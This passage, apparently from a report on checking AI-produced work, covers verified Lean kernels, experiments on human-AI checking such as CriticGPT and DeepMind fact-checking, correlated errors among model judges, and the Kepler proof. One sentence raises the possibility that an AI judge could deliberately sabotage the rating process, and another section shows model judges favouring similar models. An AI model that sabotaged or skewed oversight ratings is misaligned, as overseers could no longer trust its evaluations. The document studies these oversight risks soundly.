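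Paulson also objects to storing a complete record of each proof. Robin Milner showed in the 1970s that a proof assistant can do without one. In Milner's design, a program can create a theorem only by calling functions that apply the rules of logic, so anything the system labels a theorem must have a proof, and the system can discard the steps. Supporters of stored proofs point out that a separate program can check them again. Paulson replied on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

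That comparison now looks too harsh. By late August, nanoda had rejected several false proofs that the official kernel accepted. But these cases differ from the one Paulson had in mind, because Selsam was looking for faults in the kernel. Nobody had found an error in an ordinary proof by running nanoda on it.

Another advantage of stored proofs, which de Moura emphasises, is that the kernel can check them in a separate process, where the program that produced them can't alter the kernel's memory. Milner's design usually runs the kernel and that program in the same process and relies on the programming language to keep them separate. Even so, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two systems in Milner's tradition, to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He considers Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness, the best option. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has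 had soundness bugs, though few.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Lean's developers have since adopted the same remedy as Candle. In October, de Moura (2026) announced two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. In November, people used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

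Breitner had first had Claude modify nanoda so that it used set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify each step of a proof. The modified program could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. Con-leche instead relies on one general proof that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has an interpretation in set theory in which the theorems are true. False can't be true in any interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it, provided that this result holds and the program runs as written.

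The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent, meaning it contains no contradictions. Any proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something Lean can't prove, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

The official kernel also checked con-leche's proof, so con-leche's guarantee would be worthless if that kernel had accepted a faulty proof. This may look circular after a summer of kernel bugs, but a faulty proof would be accepted only if it triggered a kernel bug, which ordinary proofs almost never do. Other people can also check con-leche's proof with nanoda and lean4lean, though they need to read the formal statement too.

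Even with the additional safety, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads and executes roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Con-ron addresses a different risk, which is that con-leche could give a wrong verdict even though its algorithm is correct. The fault could lie in the compiler, which translates con-leche's source code into machine instructions, or in the runtime, the supporting programs that manage memory and large numbers while it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. If both checkers accept a proof, a mistake in Lean's compiler is much less likely to be the reason, because Rust's compiler would need a fault with the same effect.

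Con-leche and con-ron share an algorithm, so their agreement adds little protection against a mistake in it. Con-leche's proof is meant to rule out such mistakes, and the second compiler protects against faults that the proof doesn't cover.

### What a person still has to trust

A proof about a program does not rule out bugs in the software underneath it unless the proof covers that software too. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, kirancodes describes a bug in Lean's runtime called a buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. The bug was found beneath lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct.

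Some Lean proofs also depend directly on the compiler. To save time, a user can have Lean run a compiled program and use the result as a step in a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny false proof that Lean marked as correct because the running code of a function for extracting parts of a text didn't match the function's logical definition. The security company stressed that this wasn't a kernel bug. To check whether a proof depends on compiled code in this way, a user can ask Lean to list the theorem's assumptions.

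The checking program depends on the hardware as well as the compiler. Coopersmith (2026), discussing operating systems in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, pointed out that formal proofs did not protect computers from Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in processors. The proofs relied on a model of how processors work, and real processors behaved differently. Those flaws leaked private data, so a closer comparison for someone checking a proof is the Pentium fault, which did cause wrong calculations. Repeating the check on a processor with a different design would make it less likely that the same fault affects both results.

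The remaining assumption is that the logic itself can be trusted. Hales assesses Lean's reliability by relating it to set theory, which most mathematicians already accept. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that careless rules for forming sets lead to a contradiction, because they allow a set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it didn't. Set theorists responded with axioms that prevent such a set from existing. Lean uses type theory, another response to the problem, in which the set's definition isn't valid syntax.

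Hales finds "some reassurance" in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into a type theory closely related to Lean's. It also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. If set theory with these axioms is consistent, so is that version of the type theory.

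*Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, makes the connection more precise for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which include Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture. Such a statement is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. A mathematician who accepts those axioms therefore has no additional reason to distrust Lean's logic on these questions. The result doesn't rule out programming mistakes like the one in July, because it concerns only the logic.

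Most of these precautions take little work for the person doing the checking. Since October, one command has been enough to run a proof through the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. But the computer's work grows with the length of the proof. Based on its speed with Mathlib's 2.5 million lines, con-leche would take about 11 hours to check a billion lines of Lean if checking time rose in proportion to length. De Moura reports that Lean users are already proposing libraries of that size and that the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers can't handle them. His team is working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

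## Do AI assistants make human checkers more accurate?

Most solutions aren't formal proofs, so a kernel can't check them, but people can ask an AI assistant for a verdict and reasons. In experiments, people usually judge more accurately with an assistant than without one. However, when the assistant is the better judge, people who work with it tend to do worse than the assistant alone, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

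### How an assistant differs from a calculator

An AI assistant can back up a wrong verdict with a plausible argument, whereas a faulty calculator only shows a wrong number. Wen and colleagues found that training can make such arguments more convincing. An assistant may also have the same faults as the system whose work it checks. If both were trained on the same mistaken web pages, neither is likely to flag the mistake.

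People over-rely on an assistant when they accept its verdict even though it is wrong and their own judgement could have been right. They under-rely on it when they reject a correct verdict. Suppose an auditor suspects that a company has paid the same invoice twice, and the assistant replies that the two payments cover different months. If the assistant is mistaken, dropping the matter is over-reliance. If it has read the dates correctly, still reporting a double payment is under-reliance.

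### Critics for summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at OpenAI in which people listed the flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Half the time, people also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the training data included the criticism that the kingdom was in a video game.

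Readers listed about 50% more flaws with AI help, but they might have accepted bad criticisms. To test whether they checked more accurately, the researchers had some writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers also judged the readers' other criticisms, and considered 71% valid with help and 73% without. The extra criticisms were therefore about as good as the ones readers found alone, and checking with help took only a little longer.

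The same model wrote the criticisms and some of the summaries, so a model can help expose its own mistakes. But Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could identify some poor answers without being able to explain what was wrong. If a model flags an answer without explaining the problem, a person can do little except check it again.

### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable chatbot. In one task, participants answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions. In the other, they answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read it all. They could ask the chatbot anything they liked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

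| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Here people and the chatbot together did better than either alone. The participants' notes suggest that it helped to break the chatbot's verdict, which they couldn't check directly, into smaller claims that they could check. On the reading task, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the chatbot's facts more than its arithmetic. They also asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

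The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants in each task. The researchers wanted to study people who knew less than the chatbot, so they excluded one participant from each group who did far better than the rest without help. This exclusion made it harder to see cases where the chatbot was no use. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked, but someone checking a new research result doesn't get that feedback.

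Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the four participants' combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible false claims because they didn't know the subject well enough to object.

### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI later trained a model, CriticGPT, to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors hid subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and kept a description of each bug. Other contractors then reviewed the programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did.

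In some cases the contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. These joint reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, but no more than reviews by CriticGPT alone. Adding a person did reduce the number of invented bugs and trivial complaints, though the joint reviews still contained more of these than reviews by people alone.

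When an AI critic reports a bug that doesn't exist, a human checker may reject a correct solution or waste an hour looking for the bug. A critic that makes more comments finds more real bugs but also reports more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by searching for longer or shorter reviews, but didn't know which balance would be best for training.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critic, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is rough, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Still, it shows that some "flawless" ratings were mistaken and that a critic could help people find those mistakes. The programs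 in the main tests were short, so the results provide little evidence about bugs spread across a large project.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

People don't have to review everything an assistant does. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to divide the work. Participants recruited online, with no special training in fact-checking, had to decide whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. The researchers used 1,918 sentences from Bard, as Google then called its chatbot, and treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct.

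The AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 33 runs were usable and 20 of them rated the sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

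The AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several participants was right 80.6% of the time. When the researchers used the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and the participants' vote for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The gain came from 280 doubtful sentences, or 14.6% of the total. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. This 10.8-point improvement raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

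This method saves much human work, since people judge only about one sentence in seven. But it can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the figures, the AI classified about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences correctly, so no person would see the roughly 125 it got wrong. The method also needs a confidence score that falls when the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so it may work slightly less well on new ones.

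### Showing evidence without a verdict

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people judge the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than the people were. Ten groups, averaging 72 participants each, rated sentences with different kinds of help or none. Some groups saw the AI's whole report, including its reasoning and verdict, while others saw only its search results and the quotations it had selected.

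In a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind explained that an assistant may raise accuracy overall and still make people less accurate whenever it is wrong. An average can hide this, so the table separates the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. The starred figure is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All doubtful sentences |
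|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45%* | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it when it was right, but they also repeated mistakes they would often have avoided alone. The gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw only its overall verdict and a confidence score. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, probably because an accurate quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

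Participants relied too much on the assistant even though every version carried a notice that its information could be misleading and the tutorial told them to be critical. In a separate test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of participants who got at least 80% right, but those who saw the verdicts still relied on them too much. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it.

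Participants also spent longer on each sentence with every kind of assistance than without it, and longest when they saw only search results.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of people who saw search results and quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people were unaided. But the 89.3% came from the first round of the study and the 91.3% from a later one, when many participants had had more practice. A third round suggests that practice explains much of the difference. By then, unaided participants judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and search results and quotations no longer gave a clear benefit. Showing the whole report with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

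The most reliable lesson is that people can rely too much on AI, because full reports harmed both less and more practised people. The advantage of quotations depends on who is checking. The AI system was also weaker than today's models. A better one would be right more often, so people would gain more by following it, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

### When the pair does worse than one of its members

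In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a small correction for small samples.

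People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average g of −0.23. The result depended on who was the stronger judge:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
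| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. The first was spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. The second was classifying pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

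If the people and the AI made mistakes independently, they would disagree about roughly 48% of the hotel reviews, and the AI would be right in about 69% of those disagreements. The task was difficult because a person would have to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly to beat the AI. The combined accuracy of 69% across all the reviews implies that people settled about 60% of the disagreements correctly. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI every time, but then they would have contributed nothing.

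Approving or rejecting a solution is a choice between fixed options, so the discouraging figures are the ones that apply to checkers. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but that is too few experiments to show that dividing the work helps. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

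Most of those experiments came before today's chatbots. The newer *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. In the October 2026 version, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), so better AI systems have not removed that shortfall.

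The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most papers never tested the AI alone. The results also mix accuracy with other outcomes, such as speed and creative quality. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Dividing the work was associated with better results this time, as in the DeepMind study, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. But papers that used these methods may have differed in other ways, so the methods may not have caused the gains.

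Leaving checking to AI whenever it scores higher on average would make sense if the test cases resembled the real work and the AI had no reason to pass bad solutions. Someone checking a powerful AI system's output may not know whether either condition holds. Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved partly because an AI judge might deliberately sabotage the rating process. A person's judgement can help guard against this even if it is less accurate on average, as long as the person doesn't simply repeat the AI's conclusion.

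### When the checker shares the solver's mistakes

Like the separately written radar programs described earlier, different AI systems can make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar language models' mistakes are. The simplest version of its method compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance.

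Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, they have gone half of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0.5 makes a large difference to a checker. Out of 1,000 answers, the first model gets 100 wrong. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the second model would agree with 10 of those wrong answers. With a score of 0.5, it agrees with 55, so a person who treats its agreement as confirmation would accept more than half of the first model's mistakes.

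Goel and colleagues used a measure called CAPA, which refines the same idea in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

The researchers then asked nine models to act as judges and mark other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Part of this could reflect quality, since a good judge resembles other good models. But after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

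In one case, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a model from Meta's Llama family 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. Earlier studies had already found that models favour their own answers, and this result suggests that using a different model as the judge isn't enough to prevent bias if the two models are similar.

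Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. The study dates from February 2025, so it doesn't measure how similar today's models are. But if the trend has continued, people will turn to AI checkers most often when the checkers are least independent.

A person can reduce this risk by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion, such as the output of a program or a passage from the original document. That evidence isn't always available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The survey also mentions a 2023 chemistry project in which GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

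### A right verdict with the wrong reason

An assistant can reject a bad solution without finding what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measures this using long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Experts marked the solutions as correct or flawed and described the errors. The researchers then tested whether models could tell good solutions from bad ones, and whether they could identify the error the experts had found.

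The table shows the share of flawed items in which the best model, or a human expert baseline, identified the right error. For surgery, the baseline combined three clinicians' judgements.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |
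| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |

The models matched or beat the experts on most of these tasks. Some human scores are low partly because experts describe the same problem differently, and the medical score comes from a single clinician. Another AI model decided whether each description matched the experts', which could favour certain writing styles. The tested models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may score higher.

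On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling good solutions from bad ones but much worse at finding the error, so the two are separate skills. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. When o3 could compare the flawed solution with a correct one, it reached 79%, so models missed some errors that they could find with the right answer. A person checking a new result usually has no correct solution to give the model.

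The hardest items for both models and people were arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Suppose a program fails whenever a list is empty. An assistant warns that the program is faulty, but points to a line that sorts the list. A programmer who finds that line correct may dismiss the correct warning as a false alarm and approve the faulty program. Accepting the assistant's verdict without checking would have led to a better result, but only by luck.

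Experiments that count only correct verdicts have a weakness. Recchia and colleagues point out that an oversight method might reach the right verdicts through shortcuts that stop working on harder problems. Knowing whether people found the real error gives a better idea of whether the method would still work on those problems.

### Does regular help weaken unaided skill?

The organisational model described earlier implies that people could become worse at checking if an assistant does most of it. This would matter most in the doubtful cases, where people are useful only as long as they judge better than the AI.

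The experiments on AI-assisted checking offer little evidence on whether using an assistant erodes people's own skills. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 analysis doesn't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Most experiments compare people with and without help over a short period. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would need to randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant for months, then test both groups without one.

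The DeepMind study came closest to following the same people over time, and their accuracy without the assistant rose. Many had used the assistant in an earlier round, so some exposure to it evidently didn't stop the group from improving. But the researchers didn't compare people who had practised with the assistant to those who had practised without it. The improvement may also have come from some participants' work on other teams' fact-checking tasks, or from weaker participants being less likely to return.

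The kind of help probably also affects the checker's own skill. Someone who reads quotations still practises deciding whether they support the claim, a step that can be skipped when approving a ready-made verdict. This is a reason to prefer evidence to verdicts even where both give the same accuracy, though these experiments did not test the effect on skill.

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are getting worse by regularly testing them, without the assistant, on cases with known errors. It can also compare their accuracy with the AI's on the kinds of cases it sends to reviewers. If the AI has become more accurate than the reviewers on those cases too, sending them to people no longer improves accuracy, and the organisation has to decide whether it still wants an independent human check for other reasons.

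## Why does checking become harder as solutions grow longer?

A longer solution contains more steps that could be wrong and takes more time to check. Two simple models show how quickly these problems grow and when a tool can stop that growth. Both models use hypothetical numbers.

### More steps, more chances to miss an error

Suppose each of the n steps in a solution has probability p of being wrong, and the checker misses a wrong step with probability m. Each step is then both wrong and missed with probability pm. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one error gets past the checker is 1 − (1 − pm)ⁿ. This is the earlier spreadsheet formula with the checker's mistakes included.

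The table shows the result when 1% of steps are wrong.

| Steps | Checker misses 10% of errors | Checker misses 1% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 86% |

If each step of a solution has a 1% chance of containing an error, a checker who catches nine errors out of ten has about a 2% chance of letting at least one through in a 20-step argument, but an 86% chance in one with 2,000 steps. A tool that cuts the miss rate to 1% lowers the risk for the longer argument to about 18%, but a solution ten times as long brings it back to 86%. To keep the risk steady as solutions grow, people have to reduce the number of missed errors per step by the same factor as the length increases.

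### How far a time budget goes

In the other model, a person has B minutes, and each step takes h minutes to check without help. A tool makes the checking k times faster, but directing the tool takes r minutes per step, including choosing what to check, entering it and interpreting the output. The person can then check B/(h/k + r) steps.

Suppose a person has B = 6,000 minutes (100 hours), checking a step without the tool takes h = 10 minutes, and directing the tool takes r = 1 minute per step. Without the tool, the person can check 600 steps. If the tool makes checking ten times faster, each step takes one minute to check and one minute to direct, so the person can check 3,000. If it makes checking a hundred times faster, the number rises only to about 5,450. Even with an instant tool, the person can check at most B/r, or 6,000 steps, because directing it still takes a minute per step.

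Marro and colleagues' argument also requires r to grow with n. They say it does, because directing the tools becomes harder as solutions get longer. If each step of a very long solution took three minutes to direct, a person could check at most 2,000 steps in 100 hours. But better software could reduce r by letting one instruction cover many steps.

### When one check covers every step

Both models assume that a person has to give some attention to each step. If a single mechanical check covers the whole solution, the person only has to run it and confirm that the specification is right. If running the check takes one hour and confirming the specification takes five, the total is six hours whether the solution has 2,000 steps or two million.

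The risk of a missed error also no longer grows with length as it does in the first table, because a kernel checks long proofs as reliably as short ones. So people could realistically hope to check a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

This exception applies only if a machine can check the whole solution. Even then, the human work grows if the specification depends on many new definitions, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

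### The referees who ran out of energy

The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows both situations, because people first tried to check it by reading and then turned it into a formal proof. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than about 74% of space, the density of a cannonball pyramid. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It consisted of 250 pages of argument and over 3 gigabytes of computer code and data, according to the mathematics magazine Plus.

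The *Annals of Mathematics* asked 12 experts to referee Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Much of the work took place in a seminar at Eötvös University in Hungary, which ran for three years according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. After four years, the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel couldn't completely certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, said of the attempt to verify the whole proof, "We failed." In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the referees became exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared in print nearly eight years after he submitted it.

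The referees had examined many individual claims in detail and found them essentially correct. That is good evidence that most of a proof is right, but much weaker evidence that all of it is. If a proof has 2,000 steps and one is wrong, a referee who examines 200 steps chosen at random has a 90% chance of not examining the wrong one.

Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. An international team finished it in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report that they corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the original text. The referees had been right to believe the theorem, although the original proof needed repairs.

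A computer can check the main part of the formal proof in about five hours. The hardest remaining calculation, a large set of inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours, which the team completed in less than a week by using many processors. The mathematicians didn't have to read any of these calculations line by line.

People still had to audit the result by running the code, looking for unapproved axioms and confirming that the definitions expressed the Kepler conjecture. Hales and colleagues say that only a small part of this audit requires specialised mathematical knowledge, and that any trained user of the proof assistants can do the rest. The team had proved one theorem in Isabelle and translated its statement by hand into HOL Light, where they proved most of the others. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project, but checking it was a far smaller task than checking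 the 250 pages and the code, which the referees had been unable to check fully.

Formalisation made the proof easier to check, but writing the formal version took enormous effort, possibly more than the referees had spent on the original. That was a lot of effort to close a 1% gap in confidence. The effort required has since fallen sharply because AI can now do most of the writing, as the 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

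### What the models leave out

The error model assumes that mistakes are independent, but errors often come in groups. An author who misunderstands a definition may misuse it in ten places, and a checker with the same misunderstanding will miss all ten. Suppose the 2,000 steps fall into 200 groups of ten, and the steps in each group are all right or all wrong, and all caught or all missed. With the original error and miss rates, the chance that any error gets through falls from 86% to 18%. The average number of wrong steps that get through is still two, because each group that gets through contains ten. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance that a long solution is free of errors after checking, but it also ignores the risk that a single misunderstanding will affect many steps.

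Steps can also be correct individually but fail to fit together. A solution with 20 steps has 190 pairs of steps that might conflict, while one with 2,000 has 1,999,000. If a checker had to compare every pair, a solution 100 times as long would take over 10,000 times as much work. The Flyspeck team had such a conflict because two parts of the project used different definitions of a planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing lines), and somebody had to prove how the two were related. Good organisation limits the problem. The team made the chapters as independent as possible and broke long proofs into short lemmas, so that most steps depended on only a few others. Dependence between steps can also help the checker, because an early mistake sometimes leads to an absurd result later.

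An error in a solution does not always make its conclusion wrong. While formalising part of the Kepler proof, the team found a bug in one of the original Java programs. The original calculation had never run the faulty code, so its results were correct. But the same bug caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two of the graphs it should have covered. A solution is therefore more likely to contain an undetected error than to reach a wrong conclusion, though a harmless error can become harmful when someone reuses the work.

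Many people can share the checking. In the time model, ten people with 100 hours each have ten times as many hours as one person, so they can check up to ten times as many steps, as long as dividing the work doesn't take too much of their time. Flyspeck had groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. The definitions and lemma statements specified what had to be proved, and Hales notes that it didn't matter who proved a lemma, where or how, because the proof assistant would check it. The Kepler referees could also divide up the proof, but each of them had to trust the others' judgement.

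Collaboration created its own problems. Hales says the project ended up with three subtly different libraries for handling lists. The team also had to confirm that it hadn't lost any of the more than 23,000 inequalities when dividing them between computers. It did this mechanically, by reassembling the pieces into one theorem.

The length of a solution can also change. As Hales made the original Kepler argument more precise, it grew to almost 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then the mathematician Christian Marchal found a better way of dividing up space, which helped cut the text to about 300 pages but required longer computer calculations. AI output can also be longer than necessary. Hales reports that an AI-written formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*,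 found that code changes by AI agents were consistently longer than reference solutions to the same problems. A shorter version may help people check such work more than a faster tool would.

### Late files and rare errors

The error model also assumes that the miss rate stays the same throughout a solution, but it can depend on where the error is. In an experiment on code review, *First Come First Served* (2022) found that developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect in the file they saw last. If half the reviewers would otherwise have found the defect, only about 26% would find it there. For one of the defects in the study, 73% of participants disagreed that the file's position had affected them.

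Code review also tends to work less well on larger changes. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) describes earlier research that found this whether size was measured in changed lines or in files. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that how widely a change is spread across a program affects whether reviewers find defects. Larger changes may be more complicated, so these associations don't show that length alone makes review less effective.

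People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the problem also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

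This matters for checking AI because errors become rarer as systems improve. In 1,000 images from the visual search experiment, people would miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher rate and 3 of 10 at the lower rate. Targets became 50 times rarer, but missed targets became only about 12 times rarer. A more accurate AI system would therefore still leave fewer undetected errors, but their number would fall much less than the total number of errors.

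Reading a proof is different from searching an image, so the exact figures won't apply to proofs. Older research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert during long periods of monitoring, is even less comparable. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that soon disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A page of a proof also stays available, but readers still have to decide when they have looked for long enough, and after hundreds of correct pages they may stop too soon.

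Checkers may also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most missed rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

The problem has proved hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, which included making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt helped people find more of the rare targets. It mixed in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but it also led to more false alarms. Someone checking an AI system's work could try the same thing by planting errors, but would then likely object to more correct steps.

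### Checking the log of an AI agent

An AI agent can take dozens of actions to complete a task, such as opening websites, filling in forms and running code. Many agents log these actions so that a person can check them afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used in the studies, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the websites it visits.

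In the first study, participants used the agent for three tasks and could correct it as it worked. They still got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices.

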